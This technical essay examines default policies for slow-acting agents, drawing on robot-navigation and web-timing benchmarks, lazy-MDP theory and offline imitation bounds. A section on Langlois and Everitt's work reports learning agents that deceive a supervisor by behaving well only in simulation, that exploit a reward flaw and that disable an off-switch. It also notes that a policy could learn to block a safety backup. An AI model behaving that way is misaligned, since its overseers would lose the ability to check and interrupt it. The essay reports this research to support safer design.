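Suppose a Tetris piece falls one row every 40 frames and an agent acts every 70 frames. If the pile leaves 15 rows free, the piece takes 600 frames to land and the agent can make eight moves. If only three rows are free, the piece lands in 120 frames and the agent can make one move. Every piece that lands badly makes the pile higher, so the next piece lands sooner. Waiting in Tetris therefore leaves less time to wait later, whereas a Pokémon player who has waited for a minute can safely wait for another.

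Whether waiting can be undone affects how a designer should test a default. At the start of a game of Tetris, an agent can do nothing for several pieces in a row and still recover, so a test that covered only the opening would make doing nothing look safer than it is.

### An hour under the default

A Game Boy agent that acts once every 70 frames leaves the other 69 to the default. At 59.7275 frames a second, the default therefore controls this many frames in an hour:

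$$59.7275 \times 3600 \times \tfrac{69}{70} \approx 212{,}000 \text{ frames}.$$

If each of those frames carries a chance of one in 10,000 of entering a trap, the chance of getting through the hour is

$$(1 - 10^{-4})^{212{,}000} \approx e^{-21} ,$$

which is less than one in a billion. The same agent had a 74% chance of surviving the hour when the risk of one in 10,000 applied to each handover, because there are 69 frames in a handover. A risk figure for a default policy is useless without its unit.

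To keep the hourly risk below 1%, the chance of failure per frame has to be below about 5 in 100 million. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300 hours of play without a failure. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to run for more than 12 days.

The calculation assumes that every frame carries the same risk, independently of the others. Real risks tend to cluster. Suppose nine hours in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a risk of one in 1,000 per frame. The average is still one in 10,000, but the agent survives 90% of hours and is almost certain to fail in the other 10%. A designer who tested it only during the safe hours would see no failures. So an average risk is less informative than a list of the states in which the default is dangerous.

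### Standing still in a city

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a slow agent among pedestrians and traffic. In a simulated city, a delivery robot has to follow one of 36 routes across five maps. It is controlled by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. At each decision, the model receives recent camera frames and chooses one of 16 actions: moves of 1 to 4 metres, turns, and waits of up to three seconds. The robot stays still while the model computes, so its default is effectively the no-op.

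Xu and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each model attempted every route at the hardest setting twice, once with the city paused while it decided and once with the city running throughout.

| | City paused during decisions | City running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
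| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions per run while deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions per run while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle collision | 25 of 288 | 17 of 288 |

Collisions rose twelvefold, and about 84% of those in the running city happened while the model was deciding. Collisions during actions also nearly doubled, as expected if the models were acting on old images. The share of robots that reached their destination barely changed, so a test that recorded only arrivals would not have shown the increase in collisions.

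Xu and colleagues treat only collisions with vehicles as unrecoverable, and these end the run at once. Hitting a building at three decisions in a row also ends the run. A robot that bumps into a pedestrian or an object loses six seconds, and one that a pedestrian walks into while it is deciding loses nothing. By this definition, the running city was no more dangerous than the paused one, since vehicle collisions fell from 25 in the paused city to 17 in the running one, a difference small enough to be chance.

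The simulator also sends a vehicle towards the robot whenever the robot breaks a traffic rule. In the running city it sent 52 vehicles, and 17 hit the robot, which matches the total number of vehicle collisions. These collisions therefore seem to have followed illegal crossings rather than slow thinking on the pavement, although stopping to think mid-crossing gives the vehicle more time to reach the robot.

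The results support the no-op only if it is a minor problem when people walk into the robot. With a small robot it often is, but a person who trips over one can be badly hurt, and the simulator doesn't model injuries. The simulator can also count one long contact several times, so the 34 collisions may involve fewer than 34 pedestrians. The instructions differed between the two conditions. Those for the running city warned the models that longer moves carried more risk, and the share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of a moving city and the warning.

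### More reasoning, more collisions

The total time a model spends deciding largely explains how often it is hit. Xu and colleagues multiplied each model's average response time by its average number of decisions per run. Across eight models and three levels of difficulty, this product accounted for 93.4% of the variation in collisions, compared with 78.4% for response time alone. Eight points are few for such a fit, but the individual cases make sense. Grok 4.6 took 40 seconds per decision, stood still for about 41 minutes in a typical run and had 59.5 collisions. Inkling took 26 seconds per decision but made long moves and needed only 38.5 decisions, so it had 21.9 collisions. That was fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 8.4 seconds per decision but made 69.1 decisions.

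Asking the models to reason harder increased collisions overall. At the highest settings, collisions while the models were acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions while they were deciding rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Claude Fable 5.1's progress per decision rose from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, but its decision time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, and its collisions rose from 18.9 to 64.9. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. Its highest setting led it to make fewer decisions, and its collisions fell from 36.8 to 31.5.

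Vehicle collisions went from 17 to 14, again too small a difference to interpret. More reasoning seems to have improved the robot's actions a little while greatly increasing its exposure to people's movements. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the additional collisions are.

### Training the robot to wait in better places

Xu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded runs. They started with 105 runs by a hand-written planner that could read pedestrians' positions and speeds directly from the simulator. For training, they combined Kumar and colleagues' conservative objective with another offline method. After the first round, they let the trained policy drive, added 120 of its runs to the record and trained a new policy on both sets. For comparison, they trained another policy to imitate the planner.

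Every policy had to wait three seconds before each action. The tests used an easier setting, with 16 routes on maps not in the training data. Each policy attempted each route twice.

| Policy | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 m | Collisions per run while deciding | Vehicle collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 25.0% | 17.8 | 3.59 | 0.31 |
| Imitation, most probable action | 34.4% | 13.3 | 4.88 | 0.25 |
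| Imitation, random choice by probability | 87.5% | 6.7 | 3.41 | 0.12 |
| Offline training on the planner's runs | 78.1% | 3.7 | 1.69 | 0.22 |
| Offline training on both sets of runs | 87.5% | 2.0 | 1.16 | 0.12 |

While deciding, the best policy had about a third as many collisions as the better imitator, although it stood still for just as long at each decision. It travelled farther per decision and so needed roughly 30% fewer decisions, but that explains less than half of the reduction in collisions. It had probably also learned to stop in places where people were less likely to walk into it. A main policy can make an unchanged no-op safer by choosing where the agent stops.

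The best policy had 0.12 vehicle collisions per run, or about four in 32 runs, the same as the better imitator. Training reduced the collisions that Xu and colleagues treat as recoverable, but there is no sign that it reduced the unrecoverable ones more than imitation did.

The other imitator sometimes waited forever at crossings with signals, because it gave waiting a slightly higher probability than walking and always took the most probable action. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities solved the problem, since the robot would eventually walk. A robot can wait indefinitely on the pavement without entering a trap, but it fails to make its deliveries.

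### Auctions and ticket sales

On a computer, waiting rarely breaks anything, but an opportunity can disappear in the meantime. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 web tasks and 20 games in which timing matters. In one, the model must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. Others involve buying tickets before they sell out or reserving cinema seats while other customers take them.

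They ran the tasks with three kinds of clock. With the wall clock, the task moves on for as long as the model actually takes to respond. With the paused clock, it stops while the model is thinking. The token clock charges for the length of the reasoning and ignores the speed of the hardware. At the main setting, a model that produces *n* tokens before acting acts after

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64} \text{ seconds}.$$

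If an auction closes in 20 seconds, the model can generate at most 1,280 tokens and still bid in time. When a model finishes without producing a valid action, the test program substitutes "wait", so waiting is the default for errors as well as delays.

The best result with the wall clock came from GPT-6 Astra, which completed 44% of the tasks in its best run and 36% in all three of its runs. Two other models show how much of the difficulty comes from timing:

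| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could do most of the tasks if the environment paused while they reasoned. With the paused clock, more reasoning helped all six models in this comparison. With the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score by 14 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 20, but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Faster hardware would raise the wall-clock scores, but the token-clock results show that a model that reasons at length can still act too late.

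Speed alone isn't enough either. A model called Jev 1.13 took less than half a second per decision, but it attempted only the 30 web tasks and completed just four of them in all three runs. People acted about every 0.9 seconds in the study and completed 72.0% of the games, against 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks they managed only 7.3%, against 52.2%. (The paper's dates for the human study are later than the paper itself, so some detail of it must be wrong.)

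Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify 2,326 failures by their main cause. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 9% to overlooking a change, and 13% to acting when the model should have waited or waiting when it should have acted. These labels are rough because each failure received only one and GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models tested. In one clearer case, from a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead at 26 seconds, with free road to its right. It chose to wait for a second and crashed at 27.3 seconds. The safe waiting time at that moment was at most 1.3 seconds, and a default wait would have led to the same crash.

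Whether a missed auction counts as a permanent loss depends on what the designer wants to prevent. Once somebody else has bought the lot, no policy can get it back, but the would-be buyer still has the money, whereas a mistaken bid may be binding. The no-op is safe indefinitely if the goal is to avoid an unwanted purchase. If the goal is to avoid missing the lot, waiting is safe only while there is still time for a useful bid, and that time ends at a known moment. Many web tasks involve both risks, so the designer has to decide which mistake is worse before choosing a default.

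### Charging the agent for taking control

It would help to know in advance where doing nothing is good enough. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, describe a way to find out. They add one more action to a Markov decision process, the lazy action, which lets the default policy choose. Whenever the agent chooses for itself, it pays a fixed charge, η. Writing β for the default again, the reward becomes

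$$r_+(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) - \eta & \text{if the agent chooses } a \text{ itself,} \\ \sum_{a'} \beta(a'|s)\, r(s,a') & \text{if it is lazy.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that maximises this reward takes control only where it gains more than the charge. Jacq and colleagues call the gain the lazy-gap:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a \beta(a|s)\, Q(s,a) .$$

The gap is the value of the best action minus the average value of the default's actions. The best policy provably takes control exactly where this gap exceeds η. If η is larger than the largest gap, the agent never takes control. A designer can estimate the largest gap by studying the default alone.

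The simplest example is a grid with three rivers. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into the water loses 100. The default moves perfectly on land but at random on the bridges. Suppose that on a bridge going forward is worth 0.9, going back 0.8 and stepping off either side −100. The default's average is then about −50, so the gap between it and the best move is about 50, while on land the gap is zero. As expected, the agent took control only on the bridges.

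In Atari games, Jacq and colleagues used a default that pressed buttons at random. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent took control only just before the ball came down. In Bowling, it took control to aim and left the rest to the default, because the player can't affect a ball that is already rolling. In Gravitar, an agent that controlled fewer than 10% of the steps scored almost as high as an ordinary learning agent. In Zaxxon, an agent that controlled fewer than 30% of the steps reached 80% of the ordinary agent's score. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

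These are some of the best available figures on how often an agent can do without choosing an action. In these games, even a random default was good enough most of the time. Tetris may be similar, since Jacq and colleagues remark that a falling piece's orientation doesn't matter until it reaches the floor. Waiting may be harmless at most moments even in a game where it can be fatal.

The method has two limitations for the choice of a default policy. The first is that a lazy agent decides at every step, without delay, whether to take control. A slow agent can't do that, because its default runs for many steps before it gets another chance. If the ball in Breakout is 30 frames away, leaving one frame to a random default costs almost nothing, but leaving 70 frames to it will probably lose the ball. The gap should therefore cover the whole wait. For a wait of *W* steps, it would be

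$$G_W(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^W V(s_{t+W})\right] ,$$

where $V$ is the value of the state in which the agent regains control. This extension does not come from Jacq and colleagues, but it uses the same reasoning as Muppidi and colleagues' planning gate.

The other limitation is that the gap measures reward, not whether a loss is permanent. If a fall has a reward of −100 and the default slips once in 1,000 steps, the gap is only about 0.1. With a charge of 0.2 for taking control, the agent would leave the default in control and eventually fall. A designer can avoid this by computing a second gap in which the permanent loss counts as −1, everything else counts as 0, later losses are not discounted and there is no charge for taking control. This second gap is how much leaving the default in control raises the probability of the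 permanent loss, so the designer can compare it directly with the risk they are willing to accept.

### Sorting tasks by safe waiting time

The experiments suggest a practical test, which classifies the situations in which a handover can happen instead of whole games or machines:

1. Specify the permanent loss.
2. From each kind of state in which the main policy may hand over, run the default alone. After each step, check whether a competent policy could still avoid the loss if it took over. The last step at which it could marks the safe waiting time.
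3. Compare the shortest of these times, not the average, with the longest wait the main policy might cause.
4. Repeat the test after a long series of waits, in case they use up the available time as they do in Tetris.

For a default that does nothing, the results fall into three groups:

| Safe waiting time | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | A battle in Pokémon Blue; an unsent draft |
| Limited, but longer than the longest wait | A car far from a bend; an auction with minutes to go; Tetris with a low pile |
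| Shorter than the longest wait | The driving game just before the gap; the last seconds of an auction; Tetris with a high pile |

When the safe waiting time is unlimited, the no-op is the right default. Staggered copies make the agent faster but no safer, and a person can take as long as necessary to answer a question. A learned default might save time, but it could do damage that waiting would not. A backup controller isn't needed because the machine is already in the kind of state the controller would steer it toward.

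If there is a limit but the wait is shorter, the no-op still works, and the designer mainly has to make sure the wait ends in time. A backup controller is good at this because it can start on a timer even if the main policy never responds. A person can help if they reliably answer before the timer runs out. Keeping the agent acting is useful because fewer handovers mean fewer chances for something unlikely to go wrong. A default trained on recorded data can also use the time well, as the delivery robot does when it rolls into the lift before the doors close.

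When the safe waiting time is too short, doing nothing fails and a person's answer comes too late. Using staggered copies to act continuously helps if the main policy could foresee the problem, as it could with a bend in the road. Otherwise the agent needs a fast default that does something useful, which can be a trained policy if there are records of competent people handling such moments. Where possible, it is better to keep the main policy out of these states, as the backup approach does, for example by slowing the car well before the bend. Nobody can slow down an auction or a game of Tetris, so the designer has to use a faster policy or accept some losses.

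Changing the specified loss can move a task from one group to another. Xu and colleagues' robot can stand on the pavement indefinitely if being walked into is harmless, but it has a short safe waiting time on any busy street if one such collision in a thousand injures somebody.

The length of the wait matters just as much. A faster chip can move a task from the third group to the second, even if the default stays the same. After a breakdown, the wait has no upper limit, so every state that is safe only for a limited time becomes dangerous.

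## Whether a conservative default stays within its data after it takes over

A default trained pessimistically on records can act where standing still is dangerous, and it avoids actions that the records don't support. But the main policy determines the state in which the default takes over, and the main policy may be slow precisely because the situation is unusual.

A delivery robot's main policy might need one second to decide what to do on an empty pavement and 20 seconds on one flooded by a burst pipe. The default then runs longest in the flood, which the records may not contain. Pessimism helps when the default can reach a familiar situation, because the pessimistic value of an action includes the value of the state it leads to. It helps much less if the default has poor evidence about every possible first action.

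### How well the data cover a handover

Coverage compares how often the default meets a situation in use with how often the data contain it. The usual measure is the largest such ratio:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\beta}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)} .$$

Here $d^{\beta}(s,a)$ is the share of the default's running time spent taking action *a* in state *s*, and $d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ is the share of the record with that state and action. A ratio of 1 means the record matches the default's use perfectly. If the default takes an action in a state and the record lacks that combination, the ratio is infinite.

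Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, analyse a setting in which the bound on the error in a policy's estimated value grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$, where *C* is the ratio and *n* is the number of recorded steps. With a ratio of 20, the bound is about 4.5 times as large as with perfect coverage, and a designer would need 20 times as much data to make up for it.

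A slow main policy can raise the ratio that far by itself. Suppose unusual situations make up 1% of the default's data and 1% of the main policy's decisions, and that for each decision the default runs for 2 steps in an ordinary situation and 50 in an unusual one. Over 100 decisions, the default runs for 198 steps in ordinary situations and 50 in unusual ones. It therefore spends just over 20% of its time in situations that make up 1% of its data, so the ratio is at least 20.

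A designer who measures coverage from the machine's usual starting states will miss this. Jiang and Xie point out that estimating a policy's value accurately from different starting states requires data that cover what the policy would do from those states. The ratio can also be too strict. If value is linear in a few known features, the data only have to cover those features, so a car's default could learn about driving at 17 m/s from records at 15 and 20 m/s. It is much harder to know which features matter when the default uses a neural network to process camera images.

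### How mistakes accumulate

Good coverage at the handover isn't enough, because each action affects which state comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this for a policy that imitates an expert. Let ε be the share of the expert's states in which the imitator chooses a different action, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over *k* steps, the imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

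$$\varepsilon k^2 .$$

The square arises because the imitator has *k* chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may be in states that the expert never visited. Its error rate there could be anything, so it may make a mistake at every remaining step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the conditions for slower growth. If ε is the error rate in the states that the imitator itself reaches, the extra cost is at most

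$$u\,\varepsilon k ,$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps. To reach a low error rate in its own states, the imitator generally needs corrective data, which show what the expert would do there.

The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.001 and waits of 10 and 69 steps, the second matching the slow Game Boy agent. The last row is an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, in which each error reverses all later predictions until the next error reverses them back.

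| Extra cost | 10 steps | 69 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bound without corrective data, $\varepsilon k^2$ | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Bound with corrective data, *u* = 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Bound with corrective data, *u* = 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Kääriäinen's example | 0.05 | 2.3 |

The quadratic bound stops being informative at 1,000 steps, where it allows every step to go wrong. As a bound on the probability of a single permanent loss, it is useless from 32 steps onwards, because it exceeds 1. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound on that probability. The probability that the imitator departs from the expert's actions at any point during a wait of k steps is at most εk, which is 1% for 10 steps and 6.9% for 69. Until it departs, it is no more likely than the expert to cause the loss.

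That argument assumes that the wait begins in a state the expert might have been in. If the error rate is 0.02 in the states where handovers actually happen, the bound for 69 steps is 1.38, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit a probability. When a loss is permanent, a bad starting state can therefore matter more than compounding errors.

Even with corrective data, the bound grows linearly only if the default's mistakes leave the machine in states from which the expert can recover. In a trap, the expert can't recover either, so *u* can be as large as the number of remaining steps, and the bound is quadratic again.

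Recent theory is more encouraging for defaults with a limited set of actions, such as pressing buttons, than for those with continuous actions, such as steering. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises work showing that, with a limited set of actions, changing the training objective may remove the harmful effect of longer runs. A steering angle never matches the expert's exactly, so counting mistakes isn't a useful measure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small deviations in continuous actions can grow exponentially, even in a system that is stable by itself. An error that grew by 10% a step would be 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and about 700 times as large after 69. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage prevent this growth, even in unstable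 systems.

### Staying close to an imitator

A designer who wants the default to outperform the people in the record might train it for reward and penalise it for departing from an imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this may fail in new situations. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which for a single decision is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)} ,$$

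where π is the agent's policy and ξ is the imitator. Divergences from successive decisions add up, and the unit is the nat. An agent that is certain to take an action to which the imitator gives a probability of one in 1,000 uses up 6.9 nats.

The penalty measures distance from the imitator, which may differ from the person it imitates. For example, a person might never press a certain button, while the imitator gives pressing it a probability of one in 2,000. An agent that presses the button with the same probability has zero divergence from the imitator, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.0005. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never would.

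The main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent can exploit such doubts. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to shorter programs. When an event *E* happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns almost the highest possible reward and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x))}{\log 2} .$$

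Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something, *U* is the reward function, *v* is the reward the policy has to exceed and *x* is the history so far. The last term covers a number needed to search for the policy, and *d* is a small constant.

For every model of the person, the imitator's hypotheses also include a copy that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues reward by any means. The copy takes only slightly more code to describe. As with the twin world in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, no data from before *E* can rule the copy out, so the imitator keeps assigning it some probability, and an agent can switch to the copy's behaviour for a one-off penalty. For a default policy, *E* might be the first handover on a flooded street.

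The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows extraordinarily slowly. The danger comes from the search for reward, since a default that only samples from the imitator would take the strange action only with the probability the imitator assigns to it.

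An experiment tested part of the argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as both the imitator and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the imitator was limited to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silences, and further silence then used little because it continued the pattern. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time, and better than those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

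The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would avoid. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple. The agents' behaviour was also rude rather than catastrophic, and the evidence comes from one model and six trained agents (they discarded a seventh that had learned too little).

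One practical lesson is to limit total divergence as well as divergence per step. A default limited to 0.001 nats per frame can still accumulate 10 nats in under three minutes on a Game Boy, which is enough to allow behaviour that the imitator gives a probability of one in 22,000.

### An imitator that withholds probability

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one. Like Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent, it keeps only the most plausible models, in this case of the person, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

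$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\alpha}} \nu(a) ,$$

where α sets how implausible a model has to be before the imitator drops it. If one model gives braking 0.9 and swerving 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator gives braking 0.6 and swerving 0.1. It asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.3.

If the set of models includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person, so the agent can't do anything that the person would never do. With a small enough α, the true model stays in the set with high probability if it was there at the start.

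Asking for help is the weak point of this remedy, because the default would still need a backup controller or a safe no-op while it waited for an answer. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't test the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They suggest approximating it with several trained models, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

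### Replies and related tests

Later work supports parts of the argument without testing the pessimistic imitator itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/c}$, where *r* is the reward and *c* is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. If a bad habit appears in 1% of the original policy's outputs and has a reward 1 higher than the alternatives, it appears in 2.7% of the trained policy's outputs when *c* = 1 and in 60% when *c* = 0.2. The penalty limits the spread of a habit that the reward favours but doesn't prevent it.

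Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used such a penalty, which is no longer true. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that dropped it, and argues that correcting the reward is a more direct solution. An experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports this. The policy did much better with the penalty when it was trained on an ordinary learned reward, but better without it when the reward was pessimistic. A designer may therefore be able to put the caution in the reward, but a pessimistic reward model also has to recognise what is unfamiliar after a handover.

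*Correlated Proxies* (2024) found across five environments that limiting how far an agent's visited states departed from those of a trusted policy consistently worked better than limiting how far its actions did. This matters for a default because an agent can take familiar actions and still reach unfamiliar states. But limiting the default's behaviour can't control which state it starts from when the main policy hands over.

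Two methods approximate pessimism with several models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains a group of policies and uses the lowest reward that any of them implies. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. It abstains if it has accepted nothing after a set number of rounds. In its strictest version, which has a single round, each output's probability is the lowest that any of the models gives it, as in Cohen and colleagues' formula. The method is therefore a practical way to try their idea, although a few models could all be wrong about the same flooded street.

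### A main policy that learns about its default

The states at handover can also change because the main policy learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may be changed before they take effect, for instance by a supervisor. A handover is similar, since the default's actions replace the main policy's for a while.

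In their main test, the agent chooses between doing a task in reality and in a simulation. In reality, completing the task properly earns 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3. In the simulation, the same choices earn 0 and 1. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

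| Learning algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 3 |

The difference comes from what each algorithm assumes about the next action. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Virtual Sarsa assumes the agent will take the action it chose itself. Neither takes the supervisor into account. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid states where the supervisor intervenes. Evolution strategies test whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they also favor policies that deceive the supervisor.

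Ignoring a modification isn't always good. In one of two further tests, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent disabled an off-switch. In the other, drinking whisky made the agent's later actions mostly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the off-switch and avoided the whisky.

When the main policy pauses to compute, a routine default acts in its place. The main policy should account for this, so that it doesn't pause on a bridge. But it shouldn't learn to keep a safety backup from starting, for example by sending a hasty command just before the timer runs out.

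Langlois and Everitt note that this difference can depend on how the designer records an intervention. If the record contains the action the agent intended and treats what happened next as the world's response, Q-learning takes the intervention into account. If it contains the action that took effect, Q-learning ignores the intervention. A designer could therefore record the intended action for routine waits and the action that took effect for safety interventions. This would have to be tested, since Langlois and Everitt's experiments used tiny environments and other algorithms may behave differently.

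A main policy that takes the default into account will hand over in different states, so the old coverage figures will no longer apply. It may avoid most states where the default does badly, as it learns to do in Wendl and colleagues' method. The remaining handovers could then be the ones it did not predict, and a record of earlier handovers probably contains few of those.

### Training on the states where handovers happen

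The most direct remedy is to collect data from real handovers. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, is its closest tested relative among the methods discussed here. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains an imitator on the record.
2. The imitator performs the task, possibly with the expert taking some of the actions, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
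3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The algorithm adds the answers to the data, trains a new imitator on everything and returns to step 2.

DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, playing Super Mario Bros. and recognising handwriting. Xu and colleagues' delivery robot also improved after they added runs driven by its own policy to the training data, although they were training the main policy rather than the default.

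For a default policy, each recorded run would begin at a real handover and last for the whole wait. If an agent hands over 3,070 times an hour and 1% of those handovers happen in unusual situations, it would supply about 31 unusual examples an hour, which a person could easily label afterwards. The designer would have to repeat the process whenever the main policy changed. On a real machine, letting a half-trained default run in unfamiliar situations could cause the loss the training is meant to prevent, so the first rounds should run in a simulator or behind a shield.

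### Thinking less where the default is weak

The main policy can also keep its waits short in states where the default is unreliable. If the designer tolerates a 1% chance that the default departs from the expert during a wait, the longest wait is 0.01/ε steps, where ε is the default's error rate per step. That allows 100 steps where the error rate is one in 10,000, 10 steps where it is one in 1,000, and none where it is one in 50.

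Muppidi and colleagues' gate already varies how long an agent thinks, but it does so to increase reward, not safety. Wendl and colleagues' race car is a better test of safety, although its main policy wasn't slow.

Limiting how much an agent thinks has a drawback, because thinking is often most useful in unusual situations. If there is time, a better plan is for the agent to move to where its default is reliable and then think. The delivery robot could return to a dry stretch of pavement before working out a route around the flood.

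### Noticing an unfamiliar state

Both remedies work better if the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations. One common signal is disagreement among several learned models, which Wendl and colleagues used on their race car. But the models' predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the car's arena, with three tyres, was far simpler than a city.

The detector has to flag an unfamiliar state before the main policy starts a long computation. Once the default is in control, the agent can only switch to a backup, and it may already be too late for that. The detector's errors also add up because handovers are so frequent. With 3,070 handovers an hour, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar states causes about 30 needless interruptions an hour. If 1% of the states are unfamiliar and the detector misses 5% of those, the default takes over in an unfamiliar state about 1.5 times an hour.

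### An experiment that would settle the question

A simulator in which the world keeps moving could show whether handover states are worse for a pessimistic default than the states in its record. The experimenters would start the same default from three sets of states:

- states drawn at random from the record;
- states drawn at random from the main policy's own runs;
- states in which the main policy actually left the default in control, counted in proportion to the length of the wait.

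The test would run the default for 69 steps from each state and measure its coverage, its mistakes at each step and how often it entered a trap. If the default did worse from the second set of states than from the first, the main policy would be leading it into states its data doesn't cover. If it did worse still from the third, the main policy would be running slow at the moments that are hardest for the default. Equally good results from all three sets would support the view that pessimism is enough, at least in that environment.

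The test needs only about 1,300 independent handovers in each set to distinguish a 6.9% chance of a mistake per wait from a 10% chance. Permanent losses should be much rarer, so measuring them would take far longer.

The experimenters would then retrain the main policy alongside its default and repeat the comparison, in case the states in which handovers occur had changed. To test the first remedy, they would train one default on extra handover states and another on the same number of extra ordinary states. The second default is needed because any improvement in the first might come only from having more data.
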